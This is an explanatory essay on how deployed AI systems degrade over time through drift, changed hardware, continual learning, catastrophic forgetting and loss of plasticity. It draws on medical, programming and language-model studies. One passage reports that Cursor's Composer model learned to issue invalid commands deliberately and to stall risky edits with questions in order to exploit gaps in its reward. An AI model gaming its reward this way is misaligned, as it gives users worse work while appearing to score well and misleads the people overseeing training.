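# Can an ageing AI system still be trusted? Degradation, drift and recertification in long-running autonomous systems

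## What it could mean for an AI system to grow old

An AI system degrades when it gets worse at its task under current conditions, whatever the cause. Engineers have separate names for parts of the problem. Drift is a change over time in the data a system meets, or in the relation between those data and the correct answers. Software ageing is the build-up of errors or used-up resources in a program that runs for a long time without a restart. The problem matters most where a system runs for years and people's safety depends on it, because the tests behind its approval describe the system only as it was on the day of testing. Human operators such as pilots and doctors are subject to age limits and health screening. People with the same worry about machines often use the word "senile", which names the fear but doesn't identify what has changed in the machine or how to fix it.

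### A controller in its tenth year

Suppose sixty people live in a sealed habitat where an AI controller has regulated oxygen and carbon dioxide for ten years. Every few seconds it reads the gas sensors. It forecasts how much oxygen the residents will use over the coming hours, then adjusts the machines that make oxygen and the filters that remove carbon dioxide. It also logs its settings and uses the log to choose new ones. Engineers tested the controller for months and approved it before anyone moved in. Since then, the population and the log have grown, a maintenance crew has replaced half the sensors with a newer make, and the computer has run without a break.

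Nobody in the habitat can say whether the controller still works as it did when the engineers signed it off, even though the air seems fine. The residents can't reliably detect a build-up of carbon dioxide themselves, because too much of it makes people drowsy and muddles their thinking before it kills them.

Worry about ageing machines predates computers. Forster (1909), in *The Machine Stops*, imagined a humanity that lives underground, each person in a separate room, while one Machine supplies the air, food, light and music. The decay starts with small faults, such as odd sighs in the symphonies, mouldy artificial fruit and stinking bath water. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises prompt repairs that never come, and after a while they stop minding. The Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus is itself broken only when the beds fail to appear. Later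 the air turns foul, and one day the communication system goes dead all over the world without warning. By then nobody understands the Machine as a whole, and each person knows only one portion of the instructions.

Two parts of this plot also apply to the habitat. The equipment meant to find and repair faults can decay along with the equipment it maintains, and users' standards can change. In Forster's story, standards fall towards whatever the Machine delivers. They can also rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that the people who rate chatbots have become harder to please. A resident's feeling that the air used to be better, or that it is as good as ever, is therefore weak evidence.

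### The model and the system around it

A model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs, such as gas readings into valve settings or a question into an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a list of learned numbers that runs to billions in a large language model (a model that produces text). To set the weights, a training program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this for a great many examples. Developers often stop training at deployment, when they put the finished model to work. A model whose weights do not change after deployment is called a frozen model.

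An AI system consists of a model and the hardware, sensors, memory, instructions and software around it. In the habitat, the model is a file, and the rest of the system is the computer that runs it, the gas sensors, the log, and the program that passes each reading to the model and sends each output to a valve. Much of the confusion about ageing machines comes from applying claims to the model that are true only of the whole system.

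A brain stores its knowledge in the same tissue that does the thinking. Cells in that tissue die and connections weaken, and no surgeon can move the knowledge to fresh tissue. An engineer can move a digital model's knowledge to new hardware. For this reason the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), called the knowledge in a set of weights immortal: "The knowledge does not die when the hardware dies." Some computation, however, cannot be separated from its physical medium. According to *Mortal Computation* (2023), when that medium fails, the knowledge and its quirks are lost too.

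Disks wear out, and a stray error can flip a digit in a stored file. Engineers guard against this by keeping several copies and by computing a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file that will almost certainly change if even one weight does. A file that passes the check after ten years is therefore almost certainly identical to the original, but it still needs a computer that can run it. A program can move from one computer to another if both follow the same instruction set, the agreed list of basic operations that software may call on. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* argues that this shared reference is what frees a program from any particular machine. If nobody makes chips that follow the old list any more, the intact weights are unusable until somebody writes a translation.

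### Three meanings of "old"

Calling the habitat's controller old could mean that newer models do better, that the controller no longer suits its surroundings, or that it has become worse at a task it used to do well.

Being outclassed by newer models is the least alarming of these, and the easiest to document. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* tested eight models on 107 examination questions. Google's Gemini v1 answered 39.3% correctly and the later Gemini 2.5 answered 77.6%. Such a gap can open without the older model getting any worse. If nothing else has changed, a habitat with an outclassed controller is as safe as it was on the day of approval, though a newer controller could make it safer.

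A model can also become a bad fit because the world has changed, even if the model has not, and this is more serious. In programming, for example, people rely on libraries of ready-made functions, which change from one release to the next. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested how well models handle functions that have changed and functions that have not. Even GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 5 to 10 points lower on the changed ones. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models scored higher overall, but their scores fell along the same curve, so size alone did not solve the problem. The test compares different functions, not different dates, so it shows the mechanism rather than an observed decline. In the habitat, the growing population and the new sensors could affect the controller in the way a new library release affects a programming model.

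To show that the controller has become worse at a task, the engineers would need to test it on the same task at two dates. They might replay a recorded day of sensor readings from the original approval tests and find that the controller now chooses worse settings than it did then. The controller itself would have deteriorated, and this is the only one of these claims that resembles ageing in a person.

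### A dementia test for chatbots

The best-known claim that AI systems suffer cognitive decline comes from *Age against the machine* (Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz, 2024), published in the medical journal *The BMJ* in its Christmas issue, which traditionally includes light-hearted research. The researchers gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a set of short tasks that doctors use to screen for early dementia. It covers attention, memory, language, spatial skill and planning, and a score of 26 or more out of 30 generally counts as normal. The chatbots received the same instructions as human patients, but in typed form. They could print the word "tap" instead of tapping the table on hearing the letter A, and some had to be told to use typed characters for the drawing tasks, which patients do with a pencil.

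ChatGPT 4o scored 26, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 each, Gemini 1.5 22 and Gemini 1.0 16. All five failed to join numbers and letters in alternating order, and none drew a fully correct clock. Dayan and colleagues concluded that "age is a key determinant of cognitive decline" in chatbots as in people, and remarked that the six-point gap between the two Gemini versions, released less than a year apart, might indicate rapidly progressing dementia. They explained that "older" meant released earlier, that all such terms were metaphors, and that they were not suggesting programs get neurodegenerative disease.

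The metaphor spread further than the disclaimer. The publisher, BMJ Group, titled its own press release *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline*. HealthDay's *Chatbot "Brains" May Slow with Age* (2024) said that AI programs begin to show impairment as they grow older. Landymore's *Aging AI Chatbots Show Signs of Cognitive Decline in Dementia Test* ran under the label "SenileGPT".

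Even as a comparison between versions, the evidence on age is thin, because it rests on only two pairs of chatbots. ChatGPT 4o scored one point more than ChatGPT 4, for copying a cube, which it managed only after an explicit instruction to use typed characters. Gemini 1.5 scored six points more than the older Gemini, but two of those were for stating where it was, which no other chatbot did. Newer chatbots also don't consistently score higher across companies. ChatGPT 4 outscored both Geminis, although OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before Google had released either of them.

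Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows* reports two letters to the journal that made more basic objections. Aya Awwad, a research fellow at Mass General Hospital in Boston, objected that the test measures human faculties such as spatial reasoning and a sense of one's own location. She thought it a poor match for text-based models and irrelevant to the jobs they might do in a clinic, such as summarising medical literature. Aaron Sterling, who heads the company EMR Data Cloud, and Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford objected that the researchers had tested each model only once, when testing again after significant updates would have suited the hypothesis better.

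Dayan replied that many critics had taken the framing too literally. The humour was for the Christmas issue, he wrote, but the study's serious purpose was to question research that treats language models as full substitutes for physicians. He and his colleagues had questioned the chatbots as they would question patients to show how differently the two process information. This is a reasonable answer to Awwad, because a test that suits humans but that chatbots do poorly on does reveal a difference between them. The aim Dayan describes does not depend on the claim about age. His letter, dated 10 January 2025, three days before Sterling and Daneshjou's, does not address the objection about repeated testing.

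Their objection is decisive. Showing that Gemini 1.0 declined requires comparing its score on the test day with its own score at release. Dayan and colleagues compared its test-day score with that of Gemini 1.5, a different model, on the same day. The six-point gap combines the difference between the two models when each was new with any change in either since, and testing on a single day cannot separate them. Gemini 1.0 could have scored 16 from the start, fallen from 26 or climbed from 10, and the published result would have been the same.

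Comparing old and young people on one date carries the same risk, because generations differ in schooling and health. But doctors have separate evidence, from following individuals over time, that human brains decline. There is no such evidence for a frozen model, and there is good reason to expect that it does not decline. A commenter signing as Haamu on Language Log's *Age against the machine* described the mistake as one of vocabulary, in which the study shifts from impairment, which is a status, to decline, which is a process.

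### Testing the same model twice

Other researchers have since run repeated tests, though not with the dementia assessment. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) used a dated snapshot of GPT-5.4, a version that its developer labels with a date and promises not to change. The researchers ran it on 164 programming problems in April and May 2026 and again in August. They found no strong evidence of change, and on one of their two measures the pass rate was 0.84 both times. A few months is much shorter than ten years, but the result fits the theory of the frozen file.

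Results over longer periods are more mixed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tracked the length of answers from frozen models. For an early GPT-4 snapshot, length changed by only 0.1% a month over 13 months, well within the margin of error. Some other snapshots drifted by about 4% a month, a few towards longer answers and a few towards shorter ones. Length does not measure quality, and users may have changed what they asked, but a dated label evidently does not guarantee constant behaviour.

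In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months, keeping the snapshot, settings and wording fixed. Performance rose and fell in daily and weekly rhythms, which accounted for about 20% of the total variance. Since the weights did not change, the rhythms most likely came from the equipment and software that served the model. They are certainly not senescence, because the scores recover. Tests on two different days can therefore differ without any lasting decline, which is another reason not to rely on a single test session.

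With an online service, the model may also change without the user's knowledge. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models for 18 months on one task, predicting an electronic property of materials. On 20 November 2024 the service began directing requests to a different version, and the typical error shifted sharply within a day. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) tested Gemini twice, seven weeks apart, and Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash between the tests. Gemini classified 7 of 12 mathematics tasks correctly in each test, so its average score did not show that three tasks had changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right.

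Users often cannot check whether the model they are using has changed. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested three consumer chatbots but could record only the model names shown on screen, because none of the services disclosed the exact version. "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" are product names, and a product can get worse overnight even though every model that has run behind it remains unchanged in storage. The habitat's residents can check for changes, provided the engineers left them the original file and its checksum.

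### Would the original copy cure it?

That file allows an experiment that no doctor can perform on a patient. The residents could load the approved weights onto sound hardware with an empty memory and see whether the trouble goes away. They could also run the restored copy beside the old controller and feed both the same sensor readings. If their settings differ, something in the old controller has changed since approval. If their settings match and the air is still bad, the more likely cause is a change in the world outside the model, or a faulty sensor that gives both the same wrong readings. Whether the restored copy fixes the trouble depends on which of four causes is responsible.

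| Cause | What has changed in the habitat | Would restoring the original copy on sound hardware cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed world | More residents breathe the air, or breathe it on a different daily pattern, than in the training data. The weights are as they were. | No. The original copy meets the same new conditions and makes the same mistakes. The engineers must retrain or replace the model. |
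| Changed weights | The controller kept learning after deployment, and new learning damaged an old skill. | Yes, for the old skill. The residents also lose anything useful that the controller learned since. |
| Accumulated state | Ten years of log entries contain errors that feed into new settings, or a program has slowly used up the computer's memory. | Yes, if the restart clears the state. If someone loads the old log back in, the errors return with it. |
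| Faulty hardware or surrounding software | A worn chip miscalculates, or an update to the program around the model garbles the sensor readings. | Yes for the chip. For the update, only if the engineers restore the approved surrounding software along with the model. |

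## When the world changes and the model does not

A frozen model's error rate can rise when the world changes, because the rate depends on the inputs the model receives and which answers are correct, as well as on its weights.

### Three kinds of drift

Let x stand for what the controller receives, such as the gas readings and the time of day, and y for the correct answer, here the valve setting that would keep the air safe. P(x, y) is the probability of each combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

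P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines drift as any change in P(x, y) over time. P(x, y) is the product of P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y | x), how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input, so drift means that at least one of these has changed.

Sometimes only the inputs change, which statisticians call covariate shift. When the habitat's population grows, high carbon dioxide readings become more common, but the right response to a given reading stays the same. This does harm if the training data had few high readings, because the model learned little about them.

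Outcomes can also become more or less common. Suppose a crew replaces the old door seals and leaks become rare, although a leak still looks the same on the gauges. This is called prior probability shift. P(y | x) may change as a result, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes. Here, a small dip in pressure is now less likely to mean a leak.

Concept drift, in the narrow sense of the term, is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If the new sensors read 10% lower than the old ones, a reading that used to call for no action now calls for another filter. (Lu and colleagues, like many others, apply the term to every change in P(x, y).)

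*Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* reports measurements from a severe case. The researchers trained models to predict which callers would hang up before anyone answered. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen caller who hung up a higher risk than one who stayed. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. After the centre reorganised its staff, models trained on the earlier period scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on later calls, so they tended to rank callers the wrong way round. Adding operational measures to the inputs raised one of these models to 0.715. Some of what looks like a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes can therefore come from a variable missing from the model's inputs.

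### An alarm that gets worse without changing

Prior probability shift is easy to underestimate, because an alarm can keep passing its tests while most of its warnings become false. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of real leaks (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of cases without a leak (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 cases when 10% are real leaks and when 2% are.

| | 10% of cases are real | 2% of cases are real |
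|---|---|---|
| Real leaks | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (90% of real leaks) | 90 | 18 |
| False alerts (5% of the other cases) | 45 | 49 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 90 / 135 = 67% | 18 / 67 = 27% |
| Share of all 1,000 judgements that are right | 94.5% | 94.9% |

With p for the share of cases that are real, the general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

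The alarm is the same in both columns. The number of false alerts hardly changes, but there are far fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy rises slightly, so an engineer who watched only that figure would see an improvement. But a crew that finds nothing behind roughly three in four alerts might start to ignore them.

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to score more than five million patients for their risk of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the version trained on 2016 data, unchanged, to patients from each year between 2016 and 2020. Over that period, the share of patients who were hospitalised or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Among patients the algorithm placed in the top tenth of risk, it fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Accuracy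 and AUC stayed about the same.

The algorithm flags the top tenth whatever the overall level of risk, so when there are fewer true cases, more of its alerts are false. In 2016 it caught about 48% of the true cases. Had it kept catching that share, the proportion of alerts that were correct would still have dropped from 18.3% to about 14.4%, so the lower outcome rate accounts for nearly all of the fall. Kolla and colleagues connect the change with the COVID-19 pandemic, but other causes probably contributed, because the largest single drop in the outcome rate appears in outcomes measured by March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached the United States. They found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, when the outcome rate held steady.

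### Twenty thousand simulated deployments

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured what happens to models as time passes after training, which they called AI ageing. They gathered 32 datasets from four fields: weather in Basel, patient delays at four hospital facilities, departure delays at 15 US airports, and the closing prices of 11 stocks. On each dataset they tried four standard types of model: ridge regression (a linear formula), random forests and gradient boosting (which both combine many decision trees), and a small neural network. This gave 128 pairs of model and dataset, and in every pair the model predicted well at the start.

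For every pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they picked a random date t0, trained the model on the year of data that ended on that date, and tested it on data from dT days later. They then computed the relative error:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t0 + dT) / MSE(t0)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. An E_rel of 1 means the model predicts as well as it did when it was new, and an E_rel of 2 means its MSE has doubled.

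The models got worse with age in 91% of the pairs. Vela and colleagues don't state how large a rise in error they counted as degradation, so the figure doesn't measure severity. In some pairs the error rose gradually, with occasional reversals. In others it stayed low for a long time, in one case a year, and then rose sharply. In some, the median error stayed reasonable while the gap between good and bad runs widened, so the median didn't reflect how unreliable any single deployment had become. Some errors followed a yearly cycle, and a network trained on three months of weather data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

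Eleven or twelve pairs did not degrade. The error of one hospital model and one weather model barely changed for several years, even though the patient data had outliers and a downward trend and the weather data varied strongly by season. The choice of model also mattered. On one dataset, ridge regression stayed accurate while the neural network became less accurate after a good first year.

The 91% describes small models that predict a single number from one year of data. It does not apply to language models, which learn many tasks from vast amounts of text. The part of the habitat's controller that predicts oxygen use is more like those small models, but the percentage still isn't a forecast for it, because the 32 datasets are not a random sample of prediction problems.

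### Is ageing different from drift?

Vela and colleagues concluded that ageing is a "completely different phenomenon" from drift in the data, mainly because some models stayed accurate while their data drifted, and others degraded even though the researchers had excluded every dataset in which the quantity to be predicted changed abruptly. They had also used random start dates to reduce the influence of any particular period.

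A lasting rise in a frozen model's error requires some kind of drift. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's expected loss at a given time as its average error over P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels, at that time. If the model is fixed and P(x, y) is the same on two dates, the expected loss must be the same too. A run of unlucky cases can still raise the measured error for a while.

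The precautions Vela and colleagues took do not rule out drift. Suppose a clinic starts to see its most urgent patients first. A chart of waiting times may still look steady, with an average of 30 minutes, but the correct prediction for almost every patient has changed. P(y | x) has changed without an abrupt change in the target. Random start dates don't rule out drift either, because each model was still exposed to whatever changed between its training year and its test.

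The pairs that stayed flat show that drift is not always harmful. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) proves that even concept drift can leave the error rate unchanged. For example, a model that used to be wrong about one 5% of cases and is now wrong about a different 5% has the same error rate, although the people in the second group are worse off.

Whether drift does harm also depends on the type of model. Hinder and colleagues show that when only the inputs change, sometimes no single linear regression does well both before and after the change, but this cannot happen with decision trees. A straight line that fits one stretch of a curve will miss the next, while a tree can fit both if it has data from both.

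So ageing in these experiments is better understood as the effect of drift on a particular model. Engineers should still follow the advice of Vela and colleagues and compare candidate models for stability over time as well as accuracy at launch.

### Medical models followed for years

Much of the long-run evidence comes from hospitals and health surveys, because they record what happened to people after a prediction. Their records can also be used to check calibration, which AUC does not measure. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual frequencies, so that about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

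*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which the organisation left the models and their alert thresholds unchanged. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) replayed six years of records from Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. The model estimated each child's chance of admission, and the sum of these estimates forecast how many beds the hospital would need each day. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* took a model built on 2016 survey data to predict severe tooth loss and applied it to later surveys up to 2024.

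| Unchanged model | Period | Ranking (AUC) | Match between predictions and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients getting worse on wards (Kopanitsa, System A) | Before launch to month 6 onward | 0.82 to 0.78 | Calibration slope 1.01 to 0.71 |
| Diagnosis in clinics (Kopanitsa, System C) | Before launch to month 6 onward | 0.84 to 0.82 | Calibration slope 1.02 to 0.85 |
| Risk estimates from scans (Kopanitsa, System D) | Before launch to month 6 onward | 0.86 to 0.79 | Calibration slope 1.03 to 0.89 |
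| Child admissions (Williams and colleagues) | 2019 to 2024 | 0.852 to 0.799 | Average daily error 2.73 to 10.6 beds |
| Severe tooth loss (*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*) | 2016 to 2024 | 0.864 to 0.850 | Actual cases per predicted case 1.01 to 0.79 |

The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower value means the model exaggerates the differences between high and low risks. In most of these cases the ranking held up better than the predicted amounts, though System D lost much of its ranking ability as well. This makes sense, because if everybody's risk falls by a fifth, the order stays the same but every prediction is too high. For the Perth hospital, which admitted about 38 children a day, an error of 10.6 beds is large. The habitat's controller also has to get amounts right, so a stable AUC should do little to reassure its residents.

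*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* also shows that a model can keep ranking patients well while its predicted totals become less accurate. A model built on data from 2016 and 2017 had an AUC of 0.860 on that data and averaged 0.875 over the following six years, but its error in predicting the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to an average of 7.42. The 0.04 was measured on the data used to build the model, so the comparison probably exaggerates the rise, but an error of seven beds a day is a problem however large the rise was.

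In Kopanitsa's four systems, loss of calibration tracked missing and late inputs more closely than changes in patient demographics. This is only a correlation, and all four systems came from one organisation, but it suggests that a hospital can damage its own model by changing when and how staff enter data.

### Language models and the end of their training data

A language model's training data end on a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. After that, users ask about events the data do not cover, which is a change in inputs. The correct answers to some old questions, such as who heads a government, also change, which is concept drift.

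In *TiEBe* (2025), a test of recall for notable world events, accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and then dropped for 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' cutoffs. Most models also declined to answer more often. That is safer than the failure Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) warn of in *LLMLagBench*, in which a model blends outdated facts into its reasoning with no sign to the user.

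The decline can begin before the cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on current medical guidelines and found that accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff date. The researchers suggest that newer guidelines appear in fewer training texts because there has been less time to cite them. A model may therefore know material poorly even if it was published before the cutoff.

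*HALLMARK* (2026), which tested whether language models could tell genuine citations from invented ones, also found worse performance on recent material. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged genuine citations 35 to 62 percentage points more often when the papers were recent. Rewording the instructions alone moved such rates by 10 to 37 points, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 25% of genuine recent papers, against about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two have comparable cutoffs. The cutoff date alone evidently does not determine how badly a model copes with new material.

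*Test of Time* (2025) found no decline in eight leading models after their cutoffs on questions that a language model had written from research papers spanning 26 months. But a decline appeared when the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions. A known decline on a set of programming problems also disappeared when they had a language model reword the problems. Measured decline therefore depends heavily on how the questions are written. Some of the drop in other tests may also reflect inflated scores on older questions, which the models may have seen with their answers during training.

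How much a model's performance decays also depends on the subject matter. *TiC-LM* (2025) cites earlier research that found marked decay on news, social media and science, but less on food reviews. If the only problem is missing facts, a developer can often fix it by giving the model access to current documents, without changing its weights.

### What retraining needs, and why it can fail

When current documents are not enough, engineers have to retrain the model or adjust its outputs. They then need a trigger for doing so, fresh ground truth (correct answers or real outcomes to check outputs against), and a procedure that does not make things worse.

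The simplest approach is to retrain the model on a fixed schedule. Williams and colleagues compared ten schedules for the Perth model. Over five simulated years, the average daily error was 2.57 beds with weekly retraining, 2.73 with monthly, 4.08 with yearly and 7.69 with no retraining. The difference between weekly and monthly was not statistically significant, and monthly retraining used a quarter as much computing as weekly. Those intervals suit the pace of change at one children's hospital, and a habitat might need shorter or longer ones.

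Engineers can instead retrain when a statistical drift detector reports a problem, but many detectors monitor the error rate, which can mislead. Hinder and colleagues point out that a fixed model's error can change while the best possible model stays the same, or stay the same while the best possible model changes. If the residents' oxygen use simply becomes more erratic, every model will make larger errors and retraining won't help.

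Ground truth often arrives late. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes for patients getting worse on wards were known within one to three days, but confirmed diagnoses took two to eight weeks. A model's own output can also distort the record. If a warning prompts a nurse to treat a patient in time, the record contains no emergency, and a retrained model may learn that such patients are safe. The habitat's log has a similar gap, since it records how the air responded only to the settings the controller used.

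Even with good data, an update can improve one measure and damage another. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on surgical records from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation, and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Whenever calibration worsened, an automatic procedure determined whether to adjust the predictions to fit recent cases. Six adjustments restored the readmission model's accuracy and calibration, but the model then caught a smaller share of actual readmissions than it had at the start. Adjustments to the death and pneumonia models steadied their calibration but did not restore their accuracy. In the pneumonia model, calibration improved more for men, who made up about 91% of the cases, than for women.

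Recent data are usually scarce, and a model refitted to a small sample also fits the sample's random variation. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that a more recent model was not automatically better and that routine updating could add variability. When the model mostly overestimated or underestimated risk across the board and there were few current outcomes, a single correction that moved all the risks up or down was more reliable than refitting the whole model. They recommend the simplest update that addresses the observed drift.

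If the habitat's sensors consistently read 10% low, engineers only need to correct the readings, not retrain the controller. If the population becomes much larger and sleeps and works at different hours, the controller may need full retraining. Full retraining can erase skills the controller still needs, and it produces a model that the engineers have never approved.

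## When the system keeps learning after deployment

Engineers can let a model learn in small steps while it works, instead of taking it out of service for full retraining. A habitat controller that adjusted its weights every night could adapt to a growing population without anyone having to notice the change first. But its weights would soon differ from the ones the engineers tested, and the updates can make it perform worse.

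### How many deployed systems do this

Most systems in use still seem to run on frozen models. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost all applications confine learning to a training phase before release, because simply continuing to train on new data usually works badly. Developers commonly discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

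Medicine has been especially cautious. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, noted in 2019 that the AI devices it had cleared were typically "locked", or frozen. Healthcare Dive described the devices on the market the same way in December 2024. Manufacturers can now ask for advance permission to make certain changes, but most makers of AI devices don't do so, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Factories have fewer constraints, and Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announces a continual-learning feature for cameras that inspect products on changing production lines.

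Cursor, which makes programming software, goes much further by updating its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the new version before release. In a live comparison, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

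The model also learned bad habits from the same process. The company had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so a broken command on a hard task brought no penalty, and the model learned to issue them deliberately. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. Composer is frozen between releases and each release has to pass tests, which makes this arrangement safer than a controller that changes its own weights unchecked.

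Researchers are trying to make AI systems learn more independently. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly and raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session began from the original weights, so the result does not show what years of successive edits would do.

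### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network uses the same weights for many skills. Training adjusts those weights in small shifts, called gradient steps, each calculated from the current examples alone. Suppose the controller handles leaks well when a certain weight is 0.8, but forecasts the larger population's oxygen use slightly better when it is 0.3. If tonight's examples are all about oxygen use, training will push the weight towards 0.3. Because none of the examples involve leaks, the procedure doesn't measure the harm to leak handling. Researchers call this loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting.

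Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this forgetting in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, using images of handwritten digits. They made each new task by choosing a random rearrangement of the pixels and applying it to every image, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With ordinary training, the error on the first task rose steeply as soon as training on the second began. When they held every weight near its old value with equal force, the network kept more of its performance on the first task but could not learn the second properly.

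Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, holds each weight with a force that depends on how much the old task needs it. While the network learns task B, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,i)²

- L_B(θ) is the error on the new task alone, when the network's weights are θ.
- θᵢ is the present value of weight number i, and θ*_A,i is the value it had when training on the old task A ended.
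- Fᵢ, an entry in what statisticians call the Fisher information matrix, estimates how sharply the error on A would rise if that weight moved.
- λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one, and Σᵢ adds up the penalties for all the weights.

With λ = 2, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the total if F is 100, but only 0.01 if F is 1. Training therefore mostly changes weights that the old task hardly uses. With this penalty, the network learned a long series of scrambled-digit tasks, and its error grew only modestly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained a network on ten Atari video games in turn. The total score ran from 0 for random play to 10 for at least human level on every game. With ordinary training, the score never got above 1, because the network never learned to play more than one game. With the penalty and some other changes to the agent, it learned several.

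Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title and found much less forgetting but slightly slower learning on new tasks. A harder problem for the habitat is that the method calculates F whenever one task ends and another begins, and there is no such moment when a population grows by a few people a year.

Much of the recent work uses rehearsal instead, which means mixing old examples in with the new ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had considered this impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the store of examples would have to grow with the number of tasks. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) keeps the store small by choosing a handful of examples that push the weights in nearly the same direction as all the data so far. Its method beat every competing method on average across five text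 classification datasets. It doesn't need anyone to supply correct answers, so it can't detect by itself that the correct answers have changed.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) applies rehearsal to agents, AI systems that take many steps towards a goal. It stores records of an agent's past attempts and repeatedly trains on them while the agent keeps working. On an adversarial task, these agents forgot less than agents with frozen weights, which kept their experience only in the text they read.

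Another approach gives new knowledge its own weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method from Google Research in which a model periodically stops taking input and moves recent information into unused parts of the network. When the researchers taught a model to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another, ordinary training made it forget the earlier ones, while with the new method its performance hardly dropped. Google has published the research but hasn't announced a product that uses it.

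### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Unlike forgetting, this may leave old skills intact, but the network learns each new skill less well than the one before.

Dohare and colleagues measured this with a long sequence of equally difficult tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as cats from houses. The network was trained on 1,200 images and tested on 200 others, then given a new pair of categories. On early tasks it classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only compute weighted sums of its inputs.

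In a second experiment, the network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. The comparison at each stage was a new network trained from scratch on the same images. The experienced network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 kinds and finished five percentage points lower.

The starkest result came from a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, that learned to walk by trial and error. The researchers kept the friction of the ground constant for 50 million time steps. The robot's walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing every attempt, even though nothing outside the network had changed. However, a learning robot generates its own training data as it moves, so bad walking could lead to worse data.

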